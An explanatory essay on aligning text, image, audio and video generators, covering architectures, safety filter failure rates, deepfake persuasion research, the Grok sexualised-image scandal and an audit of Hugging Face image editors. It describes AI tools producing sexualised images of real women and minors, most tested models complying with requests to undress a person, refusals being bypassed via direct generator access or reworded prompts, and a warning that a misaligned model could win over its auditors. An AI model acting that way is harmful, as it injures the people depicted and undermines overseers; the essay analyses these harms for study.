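# Alignment of generative models that produce text, audio, images and video

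## What are these models, and what would it mean for them to be aligned?

Generative models are computer programs that learn patterns from large collections of text, audio, images or video and produce new material of the same kind on request. The best known produce text. Others produce images, speech, music or short films, and some can now produce several of these. Alignment research studies how to make such models behave as their developers and users intend. Much of this research developed around chatbots, but models that produce images, audio and video work differently, and how a model works determines at which points it can decline a request.

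Researchers call each kind of output a modality. In *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Han, Mubarak and colleagues (2025) count six that a model can produce from written instructions: text, images, music, video, human motion and three-dimensional objects. They leave out speech because they regard it as text read aloud, which software converts easily. This is sensible for a survey of techniques, but a cloned voice can do harm that a transcript of the same words cannot.

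### A language model with a separate image generator

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Nearly all such models use a transformer, a type of neural network whose attention mechanism weighs how much each earlier token matters, however far back it is. The model generates refusals in the same way as any other answer, because developers train it until the most probable next words after a forbidden request are a polite refusal.

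The older way to get pictures from a chatbot is to connect its language model to a separate image generator. The language model reads the user's request along with the rest of the conversation and either declines in words or writes a prompt, often longer and more detailed than the request. Software passes that prompt to the image generator, which has no access to the conversation. ChatGPT worked this way with DALL·E 3, an earlier OpenAI image generator.

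The separate generator is usually a diffusion model. Han and colleagues describe the principle: add noise to real data step by step, and train a network to reverse the process. In the standard recipe, a training program takes a real picture x₀, draws random noise ε and blends the two:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

Here t counts the noising steps, and aₜ falls from nearly 1 (a clean picture) to nearly 0 (pure static). The network receives the blend, the step number and a caption, and estimates the noise ε. Training reduces the squared error of that estimate. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure static, uses the network to estimate the noise, subtracts a portion of it and repeats, often a few dozen times. Every estimate takes the caption into account, so the static gradually becomes a picture that fits the caption.

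That procedure always produces a picture, so a diffusion model cannot refuse a request. Within the model itself, the most a developer can do is train it to draw something harmless instead. In the two-model design, the language model therefore handles refusals, and anyone with direct access to the generator can bypass them.

### Unified models

A unified multimodal model interprets and generates more than one modality itself. OpenAI moved ChatGPT to this design in March 2025 and described the new image generator in its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025). A system card is the safety document that a developer publishes with a model. The addendum contrasts the generator with DALL·E 3 and describes it as "embedded natively, deep in the architecture" of GPT-4o.

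A sample picture in OpenAI's launch post, *Jetzt neu* in its German edition, shows a whiteboard with the reasoning behind such a design. The text on it describes one large transformer that models p(text, pixels, sound), the joint probability of words, images and audio. The image generator could then draw on everything the model has learned from text, would render lettering better, and could pick up a style from examples in the conversation. Developers would also have a single "post-training stack", so one later round of training might shape words and pictures together. Whether refusals learned in text carry over to pictures would have to be tested. The whiteboard also lists two drawbacks: pictures and sentences carry very different amounts of data, and the model doesn't adjust its computation to what each part needs.

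Unified models make pictures in one of three ways. In the first, they work token by token. An encoder divides a picture into patches and replaces each patch with a code from a fixed list, so that the picture becomes a sequence of, say, 1,024 codes, read off a grid of 32 by 32. The transformer treats these codes as extra vocabulary and predicts them one after another, as it does words:

p(x₁, …, xₙ | request) = p(x₁ | request) · p(x₂ | request, x₁) · … · p(xₙ | request, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

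A decoder then turns the finished sequence into pixels. Because words and image codes share one stream, the model can write a refusal in place of the first code. In principle it could also stop later, but the early codes may depict only a strip of sky, and a model not trained to stop halfway will probably finish the picture.

Diffusion can also take place inside the unified model. The same network predicts text token by token and makes images by removing noise from all the patches at once, and the conversation steers this process directly, without a written prompt in between. The model can refuse only before it switches from text to image, because after that each step produces a slightly cleaner picture and cannot produce words. An outside program could inspect the half-finished image, but in the early steps it would find mostly noise.

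The hybrid method splits the work between a transformer and a diffusion model. In the small diagram at the end of OpenAI's whiteboard, tokens enter the transformer, its output goes to the diffusion model, and pixels come out. The transformer predicts a compressed version of the picture, which determines what goes where, and the diffusion model fills in the detail. The whiteboard presents this as the fix for the two drawbacks, since the compute-heavy transformer no longer has to handle every pixel. The transformer can refuse a request before it starts on the compressed picture, but the diffusion model renders whatever it receives. The diagram comes from the prompt for a sample image, so it is a strong hint about how GPT-4o works but not a published description of its design.

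### The systems on offer in November 2026

OpenAI released its current image system on November 4, 2026. The company's announcement, *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), says the system makes still pictures and short looping animations (GIFs), and that people create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools. Google's counterpart is Nano Banana, a line of models that Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* page describes as built on Gemini, its family of language models. The newest version came out in October. Finance.ua's *Google выпустила новую модель генерации изображений Nano Banana 2.1* reported that it runs on Gemini 3.6 Flash and accepts up to 14 reference images, and that the more expensive Nano Banana Pro remains the flagship.

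The two companies have diverged on video. OpenAI released Sora 2, which generated video with matching dialogue and sound effects, in September 2025 together with a social media app. According to a notice on the launch post, OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), the product has been unavailable since April 26, 2026. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives a later end date, September 24, 2026, for outside developers using the programming interface, and its *Deprecations* list names no replacement. The Associated Press's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) quotes Disney, which had licensed its characters to Sora, on OpenAI's decision "to exit the video generation business". Safety tests of Sora 2 therefore describe a product that the public can no longer use and that outside researchers cannot easily test again.

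Google DeepMind presents *Gemini Omni* under the slogan "Create anything from anything", starting with video, and lists it beside Veo, an older video line, and Lyria, which makes music. On November 5, Nangia's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026) announced a version that generates and edits clips of up to 15 seconds. Users can supply pictures of a person or product, short motion clips and audio cues. Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, cuts video generation price by 30%* (2026) adds that they can control each speaker's dialogue separately and change a finished clip by typing a follow-up request, and reports a price for developers of seven cents per second of video.

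Both companies also sell models that produce speech. Google offers Gemini Audio. In July 2026 OpenAI told developers still using its older speech models to move to gpt-realtime-2.1 or gpt-audio-1.5.

### Alignment, misuse and misalignment

A model is aligned to the extent that its behaviour matches what its developer and its user intend. The developer has to express that intention in a specification, which consists of the rules, examples and training signals that define how the model should behave. Writing a specification is difficult. While developing GPT-4o's image generator, for example, OpenAI trained a separate reasoning model on human-written safety rules and used it to find and clear up ambiguities in the company's policies.

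A model's developer and its user sometimes want different things. Suppose a man uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks for a nude version. This is misuse, which means that a person deliberately tries to get something harmful out of the model. The developer intended the model to refuse, so if it complies, one could also call that an alignment failure. But the problem starts with the man's request, so it is clearer to reserve "misalignment" for cases where the model departs from its intended behavior without anyone asking it to.

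Suppose next that the developer has placed a filter around the model, a separate classifier that blocks forbidden requests and pictures, and that the filter lets the nude through. The misuse is the same as before, but now a safeguard has also failed. Developers can measure how often this happens. For its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, OpenAI tested its models on prompts it had written to provoke forbidden images. With the GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst model, 77.0% of the prompts led to a harmless picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced an unsafe image that got through. The failure rate was 1.41% for the faster Flare model and 1.64% for the previous system, Images 2.0.

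The prompts were hostile by design, so multiplying 1.09% by 4 billion images a week would not give a count of harmful pictures. Unsafe images were identified by automated labels, which OpenAI concedes may contain errors. For sexual content, Sunburst's failure rate was 0.52%, against 2.07% for Images 2.0, but the published percentages fit a set of about 193 sexual prompts. If so, the comparison is between one image and four, and OpenAI itself found no statistically significant difference in unsafe images shown. The results don't report fake nudes of real people separately. OpenAI placed "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in a mixed category that also covers religious satire, and Sunburst failed in 1.64% of cases in that category. A card for Images 2.6 has since appeared on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, so all these numbers belong to the previous version.

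In an invented example, a woman making a farewell card asks the same tool to move a colleague's portrait from the office to a beach, and the tool returns an image of the colleague in a bikini. Misalignment here means that the model does something neither the developer nor the user intended. Taken literally, this definition also covers drawing a hand with six fingers, but such errors are mostly failures of skill and matter for safety only when they harm someone.

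The beach picture is also hard for filters to catch. A check on the request would find nothing wrong, and a check on the picture alone may not either, since swimwear on a beach is unremarkable. Researchers distinguish intrinsic safety, whether an output is harmless when judged alone, from contextual safety, whether it is harmless given the request that produced it. Only a check that compares the picture with the original portrait and the woman's words would catch the fault. OpenAI does examine uploaded images and prompts together, but says it does this to spot malicious edits, which are a form of misuse.

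### Where developers shape behaviour

Developers influence what a model produces through its training data, later training, filters around the finished model, and rules for its users.

The first step is to filter the training data. For Images 2.5, OpenAI removed some personal information and used classifiers to screen out explicit content, including sexual content involving minors. A model is bad at drawing things that were not in its training data. But filtering cannot prevent every harmful picture, because a model can combine things that are harmless separately, such as one person's face and another's body.

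The developer then trains the model on preferred behaviour. In the most common form of this training, as Han and colleagues describe it, people rank a model's responses and the developer trains the model towards the higher-ranked ones. Text models' refusals come largely from this stage, and image and video generators have their own versions of it.

Filters are added to the product around a model and leave the model unchanged. Images 2.5 has one check before a request reaches the image model, another on the text and pictures that go in, and a last one on the picture that comes out. OpenAI calls the first "upstream refusals", although a check separate from the image model refuses the request. Video needs more checks. For Sora 2, OpenAI ran safety models on prompts, frames of the finished video, transcripts of the audio and users' comments. How much a product relies on filters varies with the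 subject of the prompt. In the Images 2.5 tests, 87.7% of the hateful prompts ended in a harmless picture without any block, but only 10.4% of the sexual ones did, and the filters had to stop nearly all the rest.

Usage rules prohibit certain uses of a model, and a company enforces them by reviewing activity and suspending accounts. They are the easiest part to change after release. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI restricted Sora videos of public figures such as Martin Luther King Jr. only after protests from family estates and an actors' union. Rules and filters both depend on the company running the model on its own computers. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, can run it without either.

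## Why might more kinds of output raise the stakes?

A chatbot that can also draw and speak has all the dangers of one that only writes, such as convincing phishing emails and bad medical advice. More kinds of output raise the stakes if they make new harms possible or make the old ones worse. There are several arguments that they do, and researchers have tested the one about the persuasive power of video much more thoroughly than the rest.

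### Pictures and recordings as evidence

Suppose a newspaper reports that a councillor took a bribe, and she denies it. A video of her taking the money would normally settle the matter. The philosopher Regina Rini therefore calls recordings "epistemic backstops" for what people tell each other. Deepfakes, which are AI-made pictures or recordings of people doing or saying things they never did, would weaken that check even for people who never see one. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, denies that recordings have this special role. He thinks a deepfake succeeds only if it is well timed and catches the attention of a distracted public.

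A fake recording of the head of Sudan's army settled little for the people who replied to it. In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter shared audio that he said was General al-Burhan talking to a deputy, and accused the general of ordering soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Fact-checkers found that the audio was AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) finds that only 10.3% of the replies mentioned AI. People who distrusted the recording mostly did so because the story clashed with their politics, and some accepted the recording but rejected the presenter's account of it. People who post replies aren't typical listeners, but the case fits Sorell's view better than Rini's.

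Deepfakes could also help guilty people. Once everyone knows that video can be faked, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording. Legal scholars call this advantage the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) report in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes* that politicians can gain support by falsely calling a real scandal fake. Such claims worked less well against video than against written reports, so in 2024 people still gave video extra weight as evidence. Generators have improved a great deal since then, and that extra weight may have shrunk.

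### Experiments on belief and persuasion

The most careful comparison of video with text predates the current generators. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, ran two survey experiments with 7,609 Americans and 72 clips. The first used political advertisements, and the second popular YouTube videos about COVID-19. For each message, a participant watched the clip, read a detailed transcript of it or saw nothing. The researchers then asked whether the participant believed the events in the message really happened and whether they agreed with its point.

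People who watched video were surer than readers that the event had happened, by 0.26 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.28 in the second. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average viewer was surer than about 60% of readers. Video's advantage on attitudes was only 0.08 and 0.11 standard deviations, which means the average viewer scored higher than 53% or 54% of readers.

That second effect is fairly described as "minimal", but text had little effect either. Compared with seeing nothing, reading the transcript moved attitudes by 0.07 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.14 in the second. When the two steps are added together, video had roughly twice the effect of text, though both effects were small. Wittenberg and colleagues point out that a transcript is a dull way to present an argument, so a well-written article might narrow the gap. On the other hand,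 participants saw whatever the researchers gave them, whereas someone scrolling through a feed may stop for a clip and skip an article.

For a forgery, belief matters more than persuasion. Voters already think bribery is wrong, so a forger only has to make them believe that the councillor took the money. Video's effect on belief, the larger of the two effects, would therefore be the relevant one if it held for fakes. Barari, Lucas and Munger tested this in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, using deepfakes they made with industry partners and a professional actor. They found the videos about as credible as the same misinformation in text or audio. A summary of the work, *Deepfakes Fool Voters*, gives the sample as 5,750 Americans. Another summary, *Are Deepfakes More Influential Than Other Forms Of Disinformation?*, reports high but similar shares of people deceived,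 at 42% for video, 44% for audio and 42% for text.

The effect of a fake's format on its credibility may depend on its subject. Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, showed 982 Americans invented news stories as text, with AI-generated still images or with video. Format made no difference to the credibility of a story claiming that a missile had brought down the missing airliner MH370. People found the other story, about a peace deal between Putin and Zelenskyy, more credible with video than as text. But that video was real footage in a false context, so AI did not create the advantage, and the AI-generated stills rarely did better than text.

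Two more recent experiments had similar results. *Let's Get Reel* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, compares an AI-generated video about foreign policy with a long text, the same text with AI-generated images, and a short summary. The video changed policy preferences no more than the long text, and slightly less than the text with images. All three had a larger effect than the short summary, so the amount of detail seems to have mattered more than the format. In an Irish experiment, researchers invented damaging stories about two leading politicians and presented them as video, audio or text. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* reports that the deepfakes could deceive people but may not have been more effective than plain text.

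The evidence that video persuades better than text is weak. Wittenberg and colleagues found that people believe video more than text, but most tests with fakes have not shown the same advantage. I put less weight on the older deepfake tests because the fakes they used were much worse than what anyone can now make for a dollar. *Let's Get Reel* used generated video, but it measured emotional reactions and policy preferences, and a false event that viewers take for real could still have a larger effect.

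### Harm to the person shown

Persuasion experiments don't measure a harm that can occur without deceiving anyone. A written lie about a woman does most of its damage only if people believe it, but a fake nude can humiliate her even if every viewer knows it is fake. Users of the chatbot Grok, for example, made sexualised pictures of real people.

Some people hold that using a woman's or girl's likeness in a sexual image without her consent harms her as soon as the image exists. Others would say that the image may wrong her but doesn't harm her until she learns of it or it spreads. The disagreement matters less in practice than it might seem, because the maker can send the image to her whole school or office within seconds. The last reliable point for preventing the harm is therefore before the model produces the image.

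Some evidence suggests that fakes do damage even when people don't believe them. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes a 2021 experiment with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants saw a politician say something wildly out of character, such as Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the Capitol rioters. Most doubted the videos but still thought worse of the politicians afterwards. Fact-checks didn't repair the damage, though it had largely faded by the end of the week. The researchers didn't test a false quotation in text, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from video. *AI-Generated Deepfakes*, a conference abstract, reports that sexual deepfakes also affect how credible and competent people think a politician is. Even if the damage fades, that may not help a private person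 much, since someone can post the picture again at any time.

### Cheap to make and hard to take back

Video may raise the stakes because its cost has fallen much more steeply than that of text. Anyone could always write a lie about a neighbour, but a convincing film of him used to require a camera, a lookalike and some skill at editing. At Google's price for Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, a 15-second clip now costs a developer $1.05. Text is cheaper still, so a low price alone doesn't make video more dangerous.

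A developer that withdraws a model can't recall the files people have already saved. When OpenAI closed Sora, new clips stopped appearing, but the old ones stayed wherever users had put them. Saved text persists too, but the media differ in how well a correction works once a file is out, and the results for video are discouraging. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a deepfake of a fictional official admitting to a bribe. In their second experiment, with 275 participants, 86.5% of those who saw the deepfake without a warning judged him guilty based on the video. When a warning beforehand identified this particular video as a deepfake, 47.1% still did. Among people who watched a version with the confession drowned out by noise, the figure was 10.4%.

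The other two experiments, with 175 and 223 participants, produced similar results: 53.3% and 56.0% relied on the video despite the warning. About half of those who said they believed the warning also relied on the video. This may be partly because the official and his crime were fictional, so some participants may have taken the confession as part of the story. Clark and Lewandowsky did not test a written confession with the same warning, and people often keep relying on false text after a correction too. Their results therefore show that labels are a weak remedy for video, but not that labels work better for text.

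### Combined outputs and monitoring

Several kinds of output can also make each other more convincing. For example, a fraudster might advertise a rental flat that doesn't exist. A written advertisement alone might make a tenant suspicious, but matching photographs of each room and a friendly voice on the phone would remove the obvious doubts. A model that produces all of these from one conversation also keeps the details consistent.

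Psychological research gives the general idea some support. *Images Amplify Misinformation Sharing in Vision-Language Models*, by Plebe, Douglas and colleagues, reviews studies in which a picture beside a claim made people more likely to believe it, even when the claim was trivial or false. Hameleers and van der Meer found little or no benefit from AI-generated stills, which is a reason for caution about how far this effect extends to political news.

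Pictures may also make AI models more likely to share news, especially false news. Plebe and colleagues gave four models 500 news items and asked how likely a described user would be to share each one. Adding the original picture raised sharing by 14.5% for false items and 5.3% for true ones. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2-VL, all now old models, and worded the task to get around refusals. The result is mainly a warning for companies that let models select or repost news.

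Developers have more to check when the output is not text. A 15-second clip at 24 frames per second contains 360 pictures and a soundtrack. Developers also need to check the pictures and sound together. A picture of an election official at a lectern is harmless, and so is a voice announcing that polling stations close at noon, but the combination could keep people from voting. A filter also can't detect whether a person consented to being depicted. The same photorealistic portrait may be a gift its subject asked for or part of a campaign of harassment.

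Pictures are easier to monitor than text in one way. Once a platform has identified a harmful image, it can compute a digital fingerprint of it and block most later copies, whereas a paraphrase of a harmful text leaves little to match. Fingerprinting doesn't help with new pictures, which remain harder to monitor than text, whether a user maliciously requested them or the model made a mistake.

### An illustrative calculation

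Safety reports usually give failure rates, which say nothing about how bad a failure is. A rough estimate of total harm needs three numbers:

harm per day = harmful requests per day × failure rate × average harm per failure

In an example with invented numbers, a company receives 100,000 harmful requests for text and 100,000 for sexual images of real people each day. Its failure rate is 1% for both, so each kind produces 1,000 failures a day. Most of the text failures repeat what the user could have found on the web, and only one in a hundred does as much harm as a fake nude does to the person in it.

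| Output | Failures per day | Average harm per failure | Harm per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Images of real people | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Text, including a rare disaster | 1,000 | 1.01 | 1,010 |

At the same failure rate, the images do a hundred times as much harm as ordinary text. To reduce that harm to 10 units a day, the company would have to cut the images' failure rate from 1% to 0.01%.

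The last row changes one assumption, so that one text failure in a million helps somebody carry out an attack as bad as a million fake nudes. That adds one unit to the harm of the average text failure, which makes text slightly worse than images. Such an attack would happen about once in 1,000 days, and on all the other days the company would see only the 10 units in the first row. No test with a few thousand prompts could measure a risk that small. The comparison between text and images therefore depends mostly on a number nobody knows, and on whether it makes sense to measure humiliation and death on one scale.

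The calculation so far covers misuse. For misalignment, it has to start from all requests, because nobody asked for the harmful output. OpenAI's 4 billion images a week come to about 570 million a day. If one in ten million wrongly sexualised a real person (again an invented rate), that would be 57 pictures a day. The average harm would usually be lower than for misuse, because the woman making a farewell card can delete the bikini picture of her colleague, while someone who asked for a fake nude wants to keep it and perhaps share it. But when software publishes pictures that no person has looked at, nobody has the chance to delete the harmful ones first.

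### The case for worrying more about text

The opposing case focuses on rare disasters, such as cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons, which are among the gravest things people fear from AI. A program that breaks into a hospital's computers is code, and instructions for making a pathogen are text, perhaps with a diagram. A model that could only draw would be of little use for either. On this view, a safety team that works on images has less time for the more serious problem.

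Forgery is also old, but I find this objection less convincing than the point about grave harms. Soviet censors retouched disgraced officials out of photographs in the 1930s, and the false peace deal that Hameleers and van der Meer tested needed only a real clip and a misleading story. But forgers used to concentrate on people who were worth the trouble, and a cheap generator lets anyone target a classmate.

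Text can also be very persuasive in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 typed conversations, without voice or video, in which AI models or humans tried to change 6,923 people's views on British policy or persuade them to donate to charity. On policy, the models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for hours. In the donation test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 15 pence more than those who had talked to professional fundraisers.

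The models' advantage seems to have come from how much information they gave. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the models to the length and speed of human messages, the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. Among people the researchers contacted again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversation, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

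The findings of Hackenburg and colleagues make it doubtful that adding a voice would make a model more persuasive. The model's advantage depended on speed, and reading 294 words aloud takes about two minutes, which would remove much of that speed. However, Hackenburg and colleagues didn't compare text with other modalities, and they say that people may be more or less persuasive by voice or video.

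Experts on disinformation disagree about whether video or text is the greater threat. In the survey for *The Verification Crisis* (2026), they gave video the highest average threat rating, 6.4, and text 6.1. Some worried more about large numbers of fake comments and personalised persuasion than about a single video that fact-checkers can debunk. *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026) reports ratings from 54 experts on a seven-point scale. Political video again had the highest rating, 6.31, but most of the differences between modalities were too small to distinguish from chance. These ratings are opinions, and the experiments give little reason to rank video much above text as a means of persuasion.

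The opposing case is a good reason to put text first when the worry is mass casualties or political persuasion, but it doesn't make a fake nude less harmful to the person in it. I think this harm to real people through their likenesses is the strongest reason to say that image and video output raises the stakes, though it is almost entirely a matter of misuse. For misalignment, the most serious worry in this area comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who warn that a model with the wrong goals could win over its auditors. It could do that with text alone.

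## What is known about sexual images made without consent?

Non-consensual intimate imagery means sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without their consent. In the late 2010s, hobbyists made fakes of this kind one at a time, usually by putting a woman's face on pornographic footage, and later apps automated the work. Websites now sell "nudification", in which a customer uploads a photograph of a clothed person and gets back a nude version. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* examines 20 popular sites and finds that most explicitly offer to undress women specifically.

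With general-purpose image editors, people who would never have looked for a specialised site could also make sexual images of others without their consent. These cases of misuse differ in how much the company behind the tool did to prevent them.

### Grok on X

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI. On Musk's social network X, users can address Grok in a public reply to someone else's post. Grok gained image generation in August 2024, and by May 2025 some users were asking it to undress women in photographs. A user with no technical skill could reply to a woman's photograph with an instruction such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the edited picture in the same thread, where she and her followers could see it. With most image tools, publishing a picture is a separate step from making it, but Grok did both in response to a single request.

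In late December 2025 these requests became a trend. Users asked Grok for lingerie, transparent clothes and sexual poses, and some asked it to add blood and bruises. Most of the people in the pictures were women and girls. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, reported that users had altered photographs of her, including one from her childhood.

Wired reported in January that material produced on Grok's separate website and app was more graphic than that on X. AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, analysed 800 items recovered from the website and app and judged that almost 10% were photorealistic and showed very young people in sexual activity.

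### How many pictures Grok made

The estimates from those weeks differ widely because one is based on a single type of request and the other on finished images of several types. Reuters reviewed public requests to Grok over ten minutes on January 2, 2026, and found 102 attempts to put women in bikinis, or about 600 an hour. A separate analysis of 24 hours on January 5 and 6 found 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images per hour, or about 160,000 in the day.

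The later analysis also put Grok's output at 84 times that of the five largest deepfake websites combined. The outputs are not directly comparable, because many of Grok's pictures on X showed women in swimwear, while deepfake sites specialise in explicit material. The figure still shows how much a large social network adds to such a tool's reach.

Estimates for children are less certain still. In a sample of 20,000 images that Grok generated between December 25 and January 1, 2% (about 400) showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, and 30 of those showed "young or very young" women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated that number from a sample and counted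 sexualised images of children, a wider category than material that meets the legal definition of abuse imagery. The figure is therefore better read as a rough estimate of sexualised images than as a minimum count of criminal ones.

Musk said on January 14 that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok. Most of the counts cover images of children wearing some clothing, so they don't directly contradict his statement. The material from Grok's website and app is harder to reconcile with it.

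### The company's restrictions

xAI tightened access in several steps. On January 9 Grok's account on X stopped producing pictures for users without a paid subscription, but everyone could still use the "Edit image" button on X and Grok's own website and app. On January 14 the company announced that X users could no longer have Grok put real people in revealing clothing. Paying users of X, and anyone on the separate app and website, could still get such pictures afterwards. By March 19 the company had limited Grok's image feature on the website and app to subscribers as well.

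Requiring payment reduces the number of users and makes them easier to identify, but it doesn't change which images the model will generate. According to UA.News' *Ofcom probes X over online safety laws*, Reuters found that Grok made sexualised images even after users indicated that the people shown had not consented. In June 2026 Wired reported that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women. SpaceXAI has since stopped British users of the separate Grok service from viewing, creating or sharing pornographic content. The service kept changing, so the journalists' findings may not describe Grok today.

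It is also unclear whether Grok was acting against its developer's wishes. Vergnolle argues that Grok's safeguards "were removed, or never built, in the name of speed, edginess, and market value". She cites a press report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. X must also file annual risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on large online platforms. Vergnolle notes that none of the three it had filed assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

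X says that users who prompt Grok to make illegal content will face the same consequences as users who upload it. This approach relies on usage rules, which take effect only after Grok has published the picture. A model can be aligned with its developer and still do a lot of harm if the developer is careless. If Vergnolle is right, Grok did roughly what its developer's specification allowed, and the fault lay mainly in the specification.

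### Blocks and investigations

Three countries blocked access to Grok. Indonesia blocked it on January 10 and restored access on February 1. Malaysia blocked it on January 11 and restored access on January 23, after X announced additional safety measures. The Philippines lifted its block after five days, after xAI promised to remove certain tools.

Investigations have moved much more slowly:

| Authority | Subject | Latest step |
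|---|---|---|
| Canada's Privacy Commissioner | Privacy law | Found in June 2026 that Grok had violated the law |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Investigation still open on December 3, 2026 |
| Ofcom, UK media regulator | Online Safety Act | Had gathered evidence by October 2026; no provisional decision |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | Data protection | Investigating X and xAI in October 2026 |
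| Irish Data Protection Commission | Data protection | Opened an inquiry in February 2026 |
| Irish police | Criminal law | 244 investigations by March 3, about half on child abuse material |
| Paris prosecutors | Criminal law | Searched X's offices in February; Musk missed a hearing in April |
| California's attorney general | State law | Opened an investigation in January 2026 |

Among these, only Canada's finding is a regulator's conclusion. In its October update, Ofcom said it had examined how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it and how X decided what to remove. If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to think X broke the law, it must send the company a provisional view and hear its response before it decides, so a final decision is unlikely before 2027.

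Some of the people affected have gone to court. St. Clair sued xAI on January 15. In March three teenagers from Tennessee sued over abuse images that a Grok user had made from pictures of them, and in June the British MP Jess Asato brought a claim for misuse of private information. The city of Baltimore has also sued under consumer protection law.

### Image editors on Hugging Face

*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, July 2026), an audit for AI Forensics, suggests that Grok is not an exceptional case. It examined "Spaces" on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing open AI models. Spaces are small web applications that let anyone run a model in a browser without installing it.

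They first looked for safeguards. On June 25 they collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each, and had a language model, GLM-5.2, read the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% showed evidence of a check on the output, and none checked the user's words or uploaded picture. This method can miss safeguards, because a Space may use a model or outside service that has its own, and those would not appear in the Space's code.

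The researchers therefore directly tested nine models that powered the most prominent image-editing Spaces. They gave each model the same AI-generated picture of a person and one plain request to undress her. Seven complied. One request per model is too few to estimate a failure rate, but it does show that most of these models did not refuse by default.

Bouchaud and Semenzin put up their own image-editing Spaces to find out what people ask for. The Spaces recorded what users submitted and always returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. The researchers used Gemma 4, an open Google model, to sort the requests and checked part of the results by hand.

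About 790 of the requests the trap collected, or 73%, were sexual. The rest were ordinary jobs such as removing a background or restoring an old photograph. About 655 requests, which is 83% of the sexual ones and six in ten overall, sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture. Women made up 95% of those people. Around 53 of the sexual requests, or 6.7%, targeted a minor. Recognisable people such as celebrities accounted for only 3.6% of requests.

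The small share of celebrities fits the idea that cheap tools let people target a classmate or colleague. But Bouchaud and Semenzin say they don't know how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people and how many were AI-generated, so the number of requests for non-consensual images of real people could be well below 655.

It is doubtful that the 73% is a lower bound, although they call it one because they never advertised their Spaces as sexual. People whom other services have refused have more reason to try every unfamiliar editor they can find than people who want a background removed, who already have many good tools. A user who received an error message may also have reworded his request and tried again, and removing duplicates would not necessarily have caught that. The trap gives good evidence that such demand is common on Hugging Face's image editors, but weaker evidence of its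 exact share.

Hugging Face's rules prohibit sexual content made without explicit consent. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), updated on August 5, describes a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space, an app hosted on Hugging Face, can generate such images. The prototype found Spaces that could, so Hugging Face could plausibly search for them itself.

### Counts of child abuse images

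The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed. According to IWF's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of such abuse in 2025, 14% more than the year before.

The total is modest, but there has been a large shift towards video. In January 2026, IWF's *AI becoming 'child sexual abuse machine'* (2026) reported 3,440 AI-generated videos for 2025, compared with 13 for 2024. *IWF reports sharp rise in AI-generated child sexual abuse material online* (Jacques, 2026) gives a later figure of 3,443 for 2025. Analysts placed 65% of these videos in category A, the most severe under British law, compared with 43% of videos made without AI.

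If the IWF counted the same way in both years, it found about a third fewer AI-generated still images in 2025 than in 2024, although image generators had become better and cheaper. The overall total rose by 14% to 8,029 in 2025, which implies about 7,040 in 2024, nearly all of them stills. In 2025, about 4,590 were stills.

IWF (2026) reported finding more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, including images of children under two. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) gives the number as 6,310 still images, compared with just over 4,500 the year before. Most showed girls, and most of the children appeared to be between seven and 13.

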